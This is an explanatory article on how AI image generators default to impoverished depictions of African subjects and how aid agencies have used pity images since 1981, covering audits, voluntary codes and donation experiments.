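# Stereotypes of Africa in AI image generators and in humanitarian imagery

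## How image generators work and what the argument is about

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People make 4 billion pictures a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Most prompts are short and leave nearly everything about the picture unspecified.

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how models depict different countries, using prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". This prompt specifies a medium, an object and a country, but not whether the house is a villa in Lagos or a single room in a village, whether the paint is fresh, whether the road outside has tarmac, or whether anyone stands in the doorway. A writer can leave out such details, but a picture of a house has to show walls of some material in some state of repair.

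*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) is an early account of this problem. Any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, partly because writers leave out what they take for granted, such as the fact that the people in a scene wear clothes. They often leave out place as well. The prompt "a man counting money in a car" names no country, but the country affects what the banknotes and licence plate look like and which side the steering wheel is on.

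A model's default is what it shows for a feature that the prompt leaves open. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of "a doctor" who keeps coming out as a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" that is always tall, tiered and white. The paper calls this "attribute hallucination", as distinct from getting a requested detail wrong. The term is a little harsh, because a model has to fill in some details that the prompt omits, such as the cake's colour. Defaults are worth studying because they repeat. A run-down house is a plausible picture of a house in Nigeria, but if a hundred attempts all produce run-down houses, the pictures together imply that such houses are typical of the country. Critics say image generators have a deprivation default for African subjects, meaning a tendency to add poverty, decay or suffering that the prompt did not ask for.

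### From noise to picture

Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures with accompanying text, much of it from the web. The text often describes the picture poorly. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what is visible from captions, which add background. "Portrait of former First Lady Michelle Obama seated looking directly at us" is a description. A caption for the same picture might give only a full name, a year of birth and a birthplace. A model trained on such pairs learns which visual features tend to appear with which words, including features the words don't mention.

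Most of the models discussed here are diffusion models or close relatives. In training, the developer's software takes a picture and mixes random noise into it:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise

The weights a and b set how much of the picture and the noise remains, from a little noise to almost all noise. A neural network is given the noisy picture and the text and has to estimate the noise. After enough training, the developer can run the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the text to estimate the noise and removes a little of it, until a picture is left.

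Details that the prompt omits take shape as the picture is generated. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, running it for 28 steps per picture. They trained a language model to read the image model's internal state at steps 6, 13 and 21 and answer questions about the finished picture. Half of the 6,000 test questions concerned things the prompt had not specified, such as the colour of the letter in a picture made from "capital letter a". Answers about what the prompt specified were about as good early as late, while answers about unspecified details tended to improve over the steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were comparatively readable from the start, while textures, clothing and colours became readable later. The method shows when a detail becomes readable, which may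 be later than when the network determines it. For the house in Nigeria, the results suggest that the layout and lighting take shape before the surface of the walls.

### Why repeated runs look alike

Pictures generated from the same prompt, such as one for a house, often differ surprisingly little, even though each run begins from fresh random noise. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) used two models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell], to generate four pictures for each prompt. The sets of four had an average Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains, of about two.

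Both of those models are accelerated versions that generate images in very few steps, and acceleration is part of the problem. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes how it can weaken the effect of the starting noise. But acceleration can't be the whole explanation, because *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports a similar sameness in Stable Diffusion 3, which takes the full number of steps.

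Their account starts with what the network learned to do when the image is almost all noise. Training rewards the estimate with the smallest average squared error. If a hidden number is 0 or 10 with equal odds, the guess that minimises this error is 5, even though 5 is never the right answer. Similarly, in the first steps of a run, the network's best guess is an average over all the pictures that fit the text. This pulls every run for that text towards the same average, whatever its starting noise. The broad layout forms around that average, and later steps can only fill in detail.

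To test this, Kwon and colleagues compared the part of the internal signal that is an average over the whole picture across 100 runs per prompt. It was nearly the same from run to run and carried 51.2% of the signal's energy in the layer they measured. When they weakened it during roughly the first 15–20% of the process, layouts varied more and the pictures still matched their prompts. This result is better evidence than the similarity between runs alone. But they tested overall visual variety, using prompts from general-purpose image collections, so it is still an inference that the same effect determines how rich or poor a Nigerian house looks.

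Some of the sameness comes from choices developers make to improve quality. They can set how strongly the text steers each step, and a strong setting usually increases fidelity but reduces variety. They also tune models to produce pictures that people are predicted to prefer. Too much of this tuning narrows the range of pictures, an effect that *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls "diversity collapse".

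### The prompt that the user does not see

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually at greater length, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. This step is called prompt revision. An example in OpenAI's *Image generation* starts with a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly".

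Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that rewriting prompts is meant to produce more diverse and higher-quality pictures, and to add safety guidance intended to reduce requests for things like public figures or copyrighted characters. The page concerns DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft offered through its cloud service until March 2026. Microsoft's customers could not turn the rewriting off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says that rewriting is on by default for Google's Imagen models and that developers can disable it, but warns that picture quality may suffer if they do. Rewriting also involves some chance. In Google's example, one request for a raccoon in formal clothes led to two different rewritten prompts, one with a "finely tailored tuxedo" and one with a "dapper suit".

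Ordinary users have less control over prompt revision than developers. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that these users typically cannot turn revision off, and that the revised text is visible through the programming interface but not on the website. xAI, the developer of Grok, stopped returning revised prompts through its interface around March 2026, before the researchers could collect any. Revision can add a lot of detail. When the researchers gave Imagen the prompt "a couple", the revised prompt described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, he in a light blue linen shirt and she in a white sundress.

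So a product can fill in the details of the Nigerian house at two stages. The language model may add a tin roof or a swimming pool to the prompt, and the image model then supplies whatever the prompt still leaves out.

### Audits and automatic raters

A default is visible only across many pictures, so researchers look for it with an audit, a systematic test in which they run many prompts and count or rate the results. Basu and colleagues, for example, used the template "a photo of a [thing] in [country]" with ten ordinary things, including a house, a car, a stove and a plate of food, and sixteen countries, two of them African (Nigeria and Egypt). Four openly available models each generated 250 pictures for every pairing, or 40,000 pictures per model and 160,000 in all.

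There were too many pictures to rate comfortably by hand, so Basu and colleagues used a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about pictures. It scored each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence, from impoverished to luxury, and from 1 to 5 for maintenance, from severely damaged to excellent. A picture can score high on one scale and low on the other. A clay pot on muddy ground got 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty luxury sports car got 5 for affluence and 2 for maintenance.

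The rater also answered factual questions, such as what kind of road is visible. To turn the answers, or the ratings, into a measure of variety, the team used

diversity score = (e^H − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of possible answers and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures spread over them. The quantity e^H works as an effective number of answers. With four possible answers, a set of pictures that all show the same kind of road scores 0, an even split between two kinds scores one third, and an even spread over all four scores 1. An average rating cannot replace this. A country whose houses all rate 3 has the same average as one whose houses are half hovels and half mansions.

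To check the ratings from the vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team had people rate pictures of their own country, with 40 pictures per country and three raters per picture. Agreement between the model and the human raters was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. That is respectable, but the statistic compares only rankings, so a model that rated every picture one step too poor could still score a perfect 1. The team also found no available raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so Egypt is the only African country where people checked the affluence and maintenance ratings.

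Urman and colleagues used a vision-language model more loosely. They told it to describe each picture in detail, then counted which words were unusually common for each country. They checked 150 descriptions by eye and found no cultural content that was missing from the picture, though they call the check informal. Their main defence is that the same model described the pictures for every country, so a constant error should largely cancel out when countries are compared. An error that grows when the subject looks African would not cancel out, and they accept that the comparison only reduces the problem.

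Audits also differ in what they test. Basu and colleagues examined image models on their own. Urman and colleagues argue for auditing the whole product as people use it, including the step that rewrites the prompt, because an audit of the image model alone would miss faults in the rewritten prompt. The two kinds of audit can therefore reach different results and both be correct.

### The pictures that aid agencies use

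A version of this argument is much older than image generators. Many aid agencies are non-governmental organisations (NGOs), private, usually non-profit bodies such as Oxfam or Save the Children that run relief and development work. They depend heavily on donors, most of whom will never see the places where the money goes, so the agencies need pictures to show that a need exists and, later, that the money did some good.

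The argument is about two kinds of picture, which often overlap. A pity image presents a person mainly as a helpless sufferer, usually to prompt a donation. A familiar example is a close-up of a hungry child, alone and unnamed. Critics call such images "poverty porn" because, in their view, they use someone's misery to stir a stranger's feelings. A photograph of a poor farmer haggling over the price of seed would not normally count as a pity image, because it does not present the farmer as helpless. A white saviour image shows a white person as the helper and people of colour as passive recipients, as when a foreign nurse bends over a patient while the local staff are left out of the frame. Aid agencies have argued since at least 1981 over whether to use such pictures. Some now make campaign pictures with AI, so what a model produces by default can end up in a fundraising appeal.

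Both arguments involve two questions that are hard to separate: which remedies work, and how to measure the harm a group suffers from the way pictures depict it. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until every house it generates for Nigeria is a freshly painted villa. The average affluence rating rises to the top of the scale, and the diversity score for affluence falls to zero. This is a failure by the standard of Basu and colleagues, whose ideal is a full spread of conditions, but someone who objected only to the squalor might well call it a success.

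## Images of suffering in aid campaigns since 1981

### The parts of a pity image

Pity images follow a fairly fixed pattern. Kelly (1994), in *The Ethics of Charity Advertising*, analysed one in detail, a black-and-white advert about famine in Somalia by the New Zealand branch of World Vision, a Christian aid agency. A very thin child in ragged clothes sits hunched on cracked earth with a bowl and a mug. Adults stand behind, only partly in the frame and too far away to seem responsible for the child. The text does not give the child's name, age or family. It mentions drought and war without explaining either, and refers to the child only by calling the picture a "photograph of human disaster". A coupon lists the ways to give.

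The advert has the five features that critics usually object to: a child alone, no name, no place more exact than a country, no explanation of why the child is starving, and an appeal that makes the viewer the rescuer. Cardol (2023), in *Charity, Children and Its Challenges*, a history of Save the Children's advertising, writes that most people asked to imagine a humanitarian advert would come up with nearly the same formula. Photographers also choose what to leave out. Peter Stalker, a photojournalist quoted by Kelly, avoided smiles, although hungry people do smile, and avoided showing a family at a meal, however meagre, because they would not look hungry.

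Few pictures have all five parts, so whether an advert is a pity image is often a matter of degree. A 1993 World Vision advert in Australia gave a child's full name, Leo Kaweoyera, and his country, Uganda, and described the slum where he lived. Kelly still objected, because the advert asked readers to sponsor a child like Leo, so any other child would have served as well. A missing detail is not always disrespectful. Girling and Adesina (2024), in *Charity Representations of Distant Others*, reproduce an advert by the British charity Freedom from Torture that protects a survivor's anonymity by changing the name and using a model in the photograph. Mittelman and Neilson (2011), in *Development porn?*, judged that a 1970s sponsorship advert by Plan Canada showed children's hardship without becoming development porn.

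News photographs can look much the same as aid adverts. Kevin Carter's picture of a vulture near a starving girl in Sudan won a Pulitzer Prize in 1994. USC Dornsife's *Images of suffering can bring about change* recounts that the scholars Arthur and Ruth Kleinman asked where the girl's relatives were and why Carter had let the bird come so close. They complained that the prize rewarded the misery of "a nameless little girl". She is alone and unnamed, like the child in the World Vision advert. A documentary photograph differs from a pity image mostly in what surrounds it. A newspaper can print the photograph beside a report on the war behind the hunger, without asking readers for money. The same photograph becomes a pity image if an agency removes the report and adds a donation coupon. The Nation's *Media Starvation Diet* quotes the critic Susan Sontag, who held that images that stir people's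 consciences are always linked to a particular historical situation.

Deliberate positivism means replacing such pictures with ones of smiling, active or successful people. Girling and Adesina take the term from a 2021 article by Bhati. World Vision's Somalia advert did something similar on its second page, where a healthy girl with shining hair and a necklace smiles in front of green trees, this time in colour. The text names her village but not her. The advert still uses a lone child to represent many others and presents the reader as the rescuer.

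### Lissner's argument

The best-known case against pity images is "Merchants of Misery", an article that the Danish aid worker Jorgen Lissner published in the magazine New Internationalist in June 1981. Kelly quotes its central passages, which contain an argument by analogy:

1. Pornography exposes a person, body and soul, without respect for that person.
2. Suffering is as private as sexuality.
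3. An advert with a close-up of an African child's swollen belly exposes that child's suffering to strangers, in as much detail as the lens allows.
4. Such an advert is therefore a kind of pornography.

Lissner's argument depends heavily on the words "without respect". People often let strangers see private things, as in memoirs and hospital documentaries, and few would call the result pornographic if the subjects agreed and kept some control. The argument applies most clearly to people who haven't agreed or whose agreement means little, such as a small child in a feeding centre. Payment doesn't settle whether an image is exploitative. Sunrise Cambodia, which runs an orphanage, paid a fee to each child whose picture it used in an appeal, but the Australian Council for International Development still rebuked Sunrise's founder for exploiting the children, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reported.

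Lissner's point about double standards does not depend on the analogy. Charities for children in rich countries, such as Barnardo's in Britain, hardly ever used pictures of this kind, although in his view those children's needs were not so different. Agencies that would not show a British child this way owed some explanation for showing an African one. The absence of famine in Britain could explain why the pictures differed in severity, but not why a child's privacy should count for less abroad. Kelly suggests that agencies could use such pictures because the people in them never saw the adverts and so could not protest. This is less true now. Bond's *Putting the people in the pictures first* (2024), guidelines from the British network of aid agencies, warns that a picture meant for a British audience can quickly turn up on the Facebook page of someone in the country where it was taken.

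Lissner also objected that, by telling readers how fortunate they are, the adverts taught them that a decent life depends on material wealth. In Lissner's view, the adverts left out crime, loneliness and broken homes in rich countries, as well as the ingenuity and hospitality of people in poor ones, which made the West seem superior. Unlike the charge of pornography, this objection would still apply if the picture showed a named, consenting adult. But it is a claim about what audiences come to believe, so it needs evidence from audiences.

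### Ethiopia and the first European code

On 23 October 1984 the BBC broadcast a seven-minute news report on famine in northern Ethiopia by the journalist Michael Buerk and the cameraman Mohamed Amin. In *Appeals*, a history of humanitarian fundraising, Götz, Brewis and Werther (2020) describe its footage of bodies laid out for burial, malnourished babies on scales and a three-year-old dying on camera. Some 425 stations around the world showed the report. Oxfam's appeal for Ethiopia had raised £51,149 by the end of September. In the five days after the broadcast, the public sent £600,000 without being asked.

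Buerk spoke of a "biblical famine", a phrase that suggests drought and fate, although much of the cause was Ethiopia's civil war. A second report the next day included more about the war, but most later coverage did not connect it to the famine. The film was a documentary in form, yet Buerk thought of the reports as appeals and later confirmed having played the war down, as an advert might, for fear that viewers would give less.

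The agencies' own newspaper adverts contained relatively few pictures, according to Götz and colleagues, and these usually showed a group of children or a mother and child. In many adverts, the agencies blamed the famine on the failure of the rains. Most of the starving children that the public saw were on television. At Live Aid, the charity concerts of July 1985, film of the relief camps was accompanied by a rock song. War on Want, a British anti-poverty charity, was one of the few organisations to criticise "helpless and powerless" images in public. It printed positive scenes from Eritrea in its newsletter and brought the war back into the account of the famine with a poster that drew Ethiopian military jets as a swarm of locusts. Paddy Coulter, Oxfam's former head of media, had helped to arrange Buerk's first trip to Ethiopia, but in 1989 he too criticised the agencies. As Coulter and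 Cooper recall in *NGOs, Media, and Public Understanding 25 Years On*, he attacked them for relying on images of starving children and failing to mention the work of their local partners.

By then a research project called "Images of Africa" had studied the effect on the public. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and several NGOs took part, and Nikki van der Gaag and Cathy Nash wrote the British report in 1987. According to the summary in *Images of Africa* (sth5, 2023), they found that pictures from the media and aid agencies had largely shaped how people saw the famine and Africa as a whole, and that the continent came across as a uniform place of poverty and hardship. This is an early account of flattening, the reduction of a varied place to a few recurring features.

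The NGDO-EU Liaison Committee's *Code of Conduct Images and Messages Relating to the Third World* (1989), which European development NGOs adopted in Brussels that April, cites the project as part of its evidence. According to the preamble, emotional campaigns had saved thousands of lives but had also distorted the public's idea of poor countries. The preamble also cites a 1987 survey, which is weaker support. Even if pictures of famine had made Europeans think of the Third World as helpless, more of them associated it with trade: 63% saw it as a supplier of raw materials and 59% as a market for European goods, while about half thought that Europe's relations with it rested on its need for aid.

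Under the code, agencies should avoid images that generalise, fuel prejudice or foster a sense of Northern superiority, as well as "apocalyptic or pathetic images" and idyllic or exotic ones. Its twelve practical guidelines address most features of the pity image. Agencies should give enough information about people's social, cultural and economic surroundings to preserve their dignity, which a picture of a child alone on a white page does not do. They should make the causes of poverty apparent, whether political, structural or natural. They should stress people's ability to take responsibility for themselves, and use people's own accounts rather than someone else's interpretation. A separate guideline covers women, because agencies so often showed them as dependent victims or left them out. Agencies should also consult their Southern partners about every message. The code does not mention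 naming the people photographed or getting their consent.

### Codes without penalties

The 1989 code let each agency choose how to raise money and set no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. According to a common account, given in Texas Public Radio's *Is "poverty porn" making a comeback?* (2015), the critics had won by the end of the 1980s and agencies switched to positive images, but the pity image later gradually returned. Observers disagree about when it returned. Gidley (2005), in *Aid Cash Rivalry Leads to Poster "Pornography"*, already reported a resurgence for Reuters and attributed it to competition among a growing number of agencies.

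Kelly counted 655 promotional pictures that the five largest development agencies in New Zealand used between January 1992 and June 1993. A sponsorship advert with a single wretched child was the most common format at four of the agencies and the second most common at the fifth, World Vision. The count suggests that this kind of image was still common after the 1980s, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the code, because these agencies were outside Europe.

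Some agencies also allowed themselves exceptions. In a letter that The Independent printed as *Helping the poor when the rich have short memories*, Oxfam wrote that it tried to show the dignity and achievements of poor people, but that pictures of misery could be appropriate in particular circumstances. Kelly rejects such "selective ethics". If the exception applies to emergencies, it could also cover a good deal of advertising. In Girling and Adesina's British sample from 2021, agencies placed 59 adverts in May, when they were appealing for Yemen, Kenya and India, compared with 18 to 31 in each of the other months in the sample.

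CONCORD, the European confederation of relief and development NGOs, issued a new code in 2006, based on dignity, respect and truthfulness. Dóchas, Ireland's association of development NGOs, followed with its own in 2007. *Dóchas Code of Conduct on Images and Messages*, from developmenteducation.ie, describes the Irish code as part of a wider move from charity towards rights.

A complaint in the Netherlands in 2013 showed the weakness of the European code. The complaint, made to Partos, the Dutch association of development NGOs, accused Save the Children of breaching the code with television fundraising that degraded children. One advert showed several children in varying states of emaciation. John Hilary, then the head of War on Want, wrote in New Internationalist the following year that Partos took no action and that its complaints committee noted that the code encouraged NGOs to comply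 but did not require them to. On that reasoning, the committee did not have to decide whether the pictures were degrading. Hilary was not a neutral source because he was campaigning against such adverts, but Nonprofit Quarterly also describes the code as non-binding. Save the Children defended a widely criticised advert with emaciated children by saying that it showed the reality of the situation and had been among the charity's most successful in Britain.

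In Britain, attention shifted from the finished picture to how agencies obtain it. After Save the Children published research on its own image-making, a working group formed in 2017 and wrote guidelines, which Bond issued in 2019 and updated in 2024. Bond calls the person in the picture a "contributor" instead of a subject. Before taking pictures, the team should explain the purpose in plain language, show examples of similar finished material and make clear that taking part will not bring direct help. The contributor can change the set-up, refuse a question or stop at any point, and should receive copies where possible.

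These rules fill the gap that the 1989 code left on consent. Bond admits, though, that consent is difficult to obtain fairly, because someone who depends on an agency may feel obliged to say yes. The 2024 version also states that NGO pictures of black and brown people suffering and in need of saving have created and perpetuated racism. It does not accept truth as a complete defence, since an agency can show a real event in a misleading way. Like the European codes, the guidelines are ethical, not legal. They are also harder for outsiders to check, as anyone can see whether an advert names a child but not whether the child's mother understood the consent form.

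### The case against cheerful pictures

Several critics of pitying images consider the positive images that replaced them little better. Girling and Adesina argue that deliberate positivism only replaces one stereotype with another. In Bhati's sample, 174 of 320 images (54.4%) showed girls, infants and mothers, or only women, and changing the subjects' expressions would not change who was pictured.

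In a 2012 book on British agencies' messages from 2005/06, Nandita Dogra found that nearly half the children from poor countries were doing something, often playing or studying. Dogra argued that showing activity was not enough, because the scene and the role matter as well. In Girling and Adesina's sample, only six pictures of a single child from a poor country showed the child as active, and all six showed the child collecting water in a WaterAid advert, where the activity served to demonstrate a need. Dogra also objected to the constant use of villages, which makes Africa look backward and frozen in time. Pictures of contented farmers could leave the same impression.

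In *Charity Representations of Distant Others*, a study of charity mail, Adesina and Girling (2025) summarise the media scholar Lilie Chouliaraki's argument that market methods and digital media have moved humanitarian appeals from a morality of common humanity to a "morality of the self", which centres on the donor. They see a possible sign of this in the many pictures of British supporters and staff in the mail they collected, about 14% of the total, although half of those came from one charity, Tearfund. Kelly's material contains a clearer case from the 1990s. An advert by the Christian Children's Fund promised sponsors joy and satisfaction, and partly to reassure them, it included a small picture of a healthy, smiling child as proof that their help made a difference.

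The 1989 code gives a similar reason for putting "catastrophic or idyllic images" in the same guideline. According to the code, both appeal to charity and lead to a clear conscience instead of thought about root problems. The objection has some force, but it doesn't make the two kinds of picture equally bad. A smiling child who has agreed to be photographed has not suffered the exposure that Lissner described. The main fault that cheerful pictures share with pity images is missing context, which agencies could add while still using cheerful pictures.

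### What researchers counted

The most detailed recent count is by Girling and Adesina, who collected 363 charity adverts from 17 British weekend newspapers between March and August 2021. The 187 adverts for overseas causes contained 541 images of people, and 56% of these images showed Africa. Girling and Adesina compared the people in the images with those in Dogra's material from 2005/06.

| Who appears | 2005/06 | 2021 |
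|---|---|---|
| Children from poor countries, without their mothers | 42% | 21% |
| Women from poor countries, including mothers with children | 30% | 29% |
| Of which mothers with children | 17% | 11% |

The share of children halved. The combined share of children and mothers with children fell by slightly less than half, from 59% to 32%. The share of women barely changed, but their roles differed, since the 29% adds up only if it includes female doctors, nurses and other local leaders. Such leaders, men and women together, appeared in 20% of the 2021 images. Only four images showed the white saviour in its plainest form, with a leader from a rich country paired with a child from a poor one.

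Girling and Adesina classed the children who still appeared as passive in 88 of the 94 pictures of a single child and in all 61 pictures of a mother and child. Dogra had found nearly half the children active, so the agencies may have been showing fewer children but portraying them as more helpless. However, the two studies may have used different definitions of "passive", and Girling and Adesina's figures are inconsistent. One table has 47 passive and 7 active women and another has 32 and 24, so their results for women are best left aside.

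Images of visible suffering seem to have declined sharply. Vossen, Van Gorp and Schulpen studied 284 Dutch, Flemish and British adverts from 2011 to early 2014. They called an image "pitiful" if people in it were visibly suffering from malnutrition, illness or hardship (crying, bleeding, dirty or sick), and found that 34% of the British adverts used such images. In 2021 Girling and Adesina found 62 pitiful images, or 11%.

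The first percentage is a share of adverts and the second a share of images, so they are not directly comparable. Sixty of the 62 images came from a single leaflet with three such pictures, which the charity Sightsavers inserted in newspapers 20 times. The other two came from Operation Smile, a medical charity. Counting each insertion as one advert gives 21 or 22 adverts out of 187, or about 12%, which is still lower than the earlier 34%. But the earlier study included television and magazines, while the later one covered only newspapers. The advert behind the Dutch complaint ran on television, so a sample like the one from 2021 would not have included it.

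Girling and Adesina kept duplicates to measure how often the public saw each kind of picture. This is sensible, but it lets a few charities' decisions dominate the results. Without the Sightsavers leaflet, only two pitiful images remain in six months of newspapers. Doctors Without Borders placed 53 of the 187 adverts, so its choice of images strongly affects every average. Of the 41 images from Kenya, 40 came from one Christian Aid leaflet. The pandemic also increased the share of images about health, which reached 68%. The adverts had a narrow readership, since 83% appeared in The Observer, The Guardian, The Times and iWeekend, and none in The Sun or the Daily Mail.

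The definition of "pitiful" also excludes images of a clean, healthy-looking child sitting alone and unnamed. In the 2021 sample, 45% of the people were unnamed, although 74% of the images came with the name of a country. So agencies had largely stopped showing open distress in these newspapers, but other features of pity imagery were still common.

Direct mail gives agencies more room for context than newspaper adverts. To study it, Adesina and Girling made small donations to nine British charities and kept the 31 packs, containing 589 images, that arrived over the following year. Africa again appeared most often, in 51% of the images, while Asia appeared in 12%. In 2021, Africa received 33.6% of global aid and Asia 23%. At Christian Aid, 72% of the images showed Africa, although only half of the 14 countries it worked in were African. Five of the nine charities had no adverts in the earlier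 newspaper sample, so differences between the two studies may reflect different charities as much as different media. But in both studies, the images showed Africa as the place that needs help more often than anywhere else.

Such pictures also appear outside fundraising. In *The use of imagery in global health*, Charani, Shariq and colleagues (2023) analysed images from the organisations that set global health policy, especially in reports on vaccination and on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs. They concluded that these images showed women and children from poorer countries with less dignity, respect and power than people from rich ones. They also found no evidence of consent for intrusive and out-of-context images, particularly of children. A report on vaccination does not have to raise donations, so competition for them can't be the whole explanation. Habit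 and picture libraries full of older photographs may also contribute.

### What the voluntary codes changed

If the European code of 1989 reduced the use of pity images in Britain, it did so slowly, since Vossen and colleagues' figure of 34% dates from more than twenty years later. They also found that British charities used pitiful images about twice as often as Dutch and Flemish charities did. The wording of the codes cannot explain that difference, because the same European codes applied to all of them.

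Girling and Adesina point to two other events shortly before the low count of 2021. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, many charities adopted or revised their policies on images. The pandemic stopped agencies from flying in their own staff and forced them to hire local photographers. Oxfam and WaterAid also published new rules in 2020 and 2021. An agency can enforce rules on its own staff in a way that a European confederation could not. The bodies that write the shared codes often have no time to monitor whether the codes work, so nobody has good evidence on how much any one code contributed.

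The codes probably influenced aid imagery mostly indirectly, by giving critics and staff an agreed account of what was wrong with the pictures. Kelly used this account as a standard in New Zealand, the complainants used it in the Netherlands, and similar demands later appeared in the agencies' own rules. But an agency that believed in an advert could keep showing it, as Save the Children did.

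## What such images do to donors and to the people shown

### The revenue objection

There is a serious moral argument for an agency to keep using pictures of starving children. If such a picture raises more money than a gentler one, and the agency spends the money on food and medicine, then giving up the picture leaves some people without them. These people are easy to leave out of the debate because nobody can photograph them. The BBC's 1984 film from Ethiopia, for example, played down the war but brought in a rush of donations.

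Cameron and Kwiecien (2022), in *Navigating the tensions between ethics and effectiveness in development communications and marketing*, complain that most academic critics ignore this cost. In a passage that Girling and Adesina quote, they argue that anyone who objects to emotional hooks, celebrities and missing context in effect tells agencies to "voluntarily cut their revenue". They interviewed 16 senior communications officers at Canadian NGOs and six marketing firms, and most of them did not see their work from an ethical perspective. Crombie (2025), in *Ethical storytelling can help us fight back against the aid cuts*, writes that interest in ethical storytelling appears to have waned since governments cut foreign aid, as agencies look for donations to fill the gap.

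In the quoted passage, Cameron and Kwiecien first write that pictures acceptable to the critics "could well fail" to attract donations, and then conclude as if they certainly would fail. Higher revenue for one agency also doesn't always mean more aid overall. If a donor moved by a picture gives £20 that would otherwise have gone to another agency, the total given stays the same.

People on both sides also tend to confuse three possible effects of an appeal: the immediate gift, whether the donor keeps giving, and what the donor comes to believe about Africa. An appeal could do well on one and badly on another. Nearly all the experiments measure only the immediate gift.

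### Sad faces and happy faces

In a study led by Alex Genevsky, which included real donations, positive and negative appeals both worked best when their emotional elements matched in tone, according to The European's *Matching words and images helps charities raise more money, study finds*. An agency that replaces a picture of a crying child with one of a smiling child but keeps the desperate text might therefore raise less, and wrongly conclude that the smiling picture was the cause. Recent experiments do not show that pictures of suffering generally raise more.

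*Poverty porn as humanitarian business* (Shabbir et al., 2024) describes an eye-tracking experiment with 236 people that varied the message and the announcer in adverts with images of starving children. An informative message from a white woman attracted the most attention. This result only partly supports either side, since the message was factual but the announcer fits the white saviour image. Attention also does not necessarily lead to donations.

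*The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements* (Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro, 2022) is the most direct test of sad pictures, with five studies and 2,141 participants. *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026) summarises the results for fundraisers. Sad faces made viewers more sympathetic, but also more likely to think that the charity was manipulating them. These reactions cancelled out, so sad faces did not significantly increase giving compared with happy or neutral ones. Sad faces also gave viewers a worse opinion of the campaign, although this effect was smaller when the picture was less prominent in the advert.

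The best evidence for the fundraisers is older. In *The Face of Need*, Small and Verrochi (2009) paid 151 students and university staff $10 each, then gave them a flier for children's cancer research and an envelope for donating any part of the money. Each flier showed one of two children with a sad, happy or neutral expression. Of those who saw a sad face, 77.4% gave something, compared with 52.1% for a happy face and 52.0% for a neutral one. The average donations were $2.49, $1.37 and $1.38, respectively.

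The expression on the child's face accounted for about 5% of the variation in donations (partial eta squared = .05). This is a modest effect on any one person, but it could matter a good deal to a charity that sends out a million fliers. The sad face raised donations because it increased the number of people who gave. Among the 90 or so who gave, the amounts did not differ reliably.

In a second study, with 130 people, Small and Verrochi examined why the sad child drew more sympathy. Participants who saw the sad child felt sadder themselves, averaging 2.38 on a five-point scale compared with 1.66 among those who saw the happy child, and this sadness helped explain their greater sympathy. The researchers call this emotional contagion. In a third study, it faded when people were analysing other information about the charity.

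These results conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, whose work deserves more weight because it covers many more people. Even if the older result is right, it supports pity images less than it seems to. The children in the photographs were healthy kindergarten pupils, photographed with permission and without rags or swollen bellies. If a sad expression is what raises money, an agency could use one without showing the bodily suffering that Lissner objected to.

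The two kinds of picture may also work on different people. The Conversation's *Do happy faces or sad faces raise more money?* suggests that people already involved with charities should respond better to happy faces, which show them that giving makes a difference, while people with little involvement must see sad faces to be convinced that the need is urgent. If so, tests on an agency's existing donors would not show which pictures attract new donors.

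Survey results are similarly mixed. SOFII's *Fundraisers, you don't have to choose between dignity and donations* reports that Blue State, an agency that designs fundraising campaigns, has surveyed more than 6,000 British adults over three years. In Blue State's *Dignity Without Dilution*, 32% picked stereotypical images of distress as most likely to make them give, the highest share for any kind of image, but 36% said such images would put them off. Slightly fewer, 26%, picked pictures of local staff and visible results, and 22% said these would put them off. Neutral or positive pictures with no visible need came last, at 17%.

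Blue State treats the stereotypical images as a net loss because they put off more people than they attract. But the images may not reduce revenue, since some of the people put off would never have given anyway. Blue State also sells the kind of campaign its survey favours, and what people say they would give doesn't reliably predict what they do give. The low score for cheerful pictures is a useful warning to agencies whose only change has been to show people smiling.

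### One named child or millions of people

The identifiable victim effect gives fundraisers another reason to show a child alone. It is the supposed tendency to give more to one specific person than to many people described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was "desperately poor" and faced hunger or even starvation. The other gave figures, such as three million Zambians going hungry.

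In their first study, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. In another study, with 159 people, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14, and a third group that read both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating sympathy for large numbers of people. People also gave less to Rokia after reading a short lesson about the effect or answering arithmetic questions.

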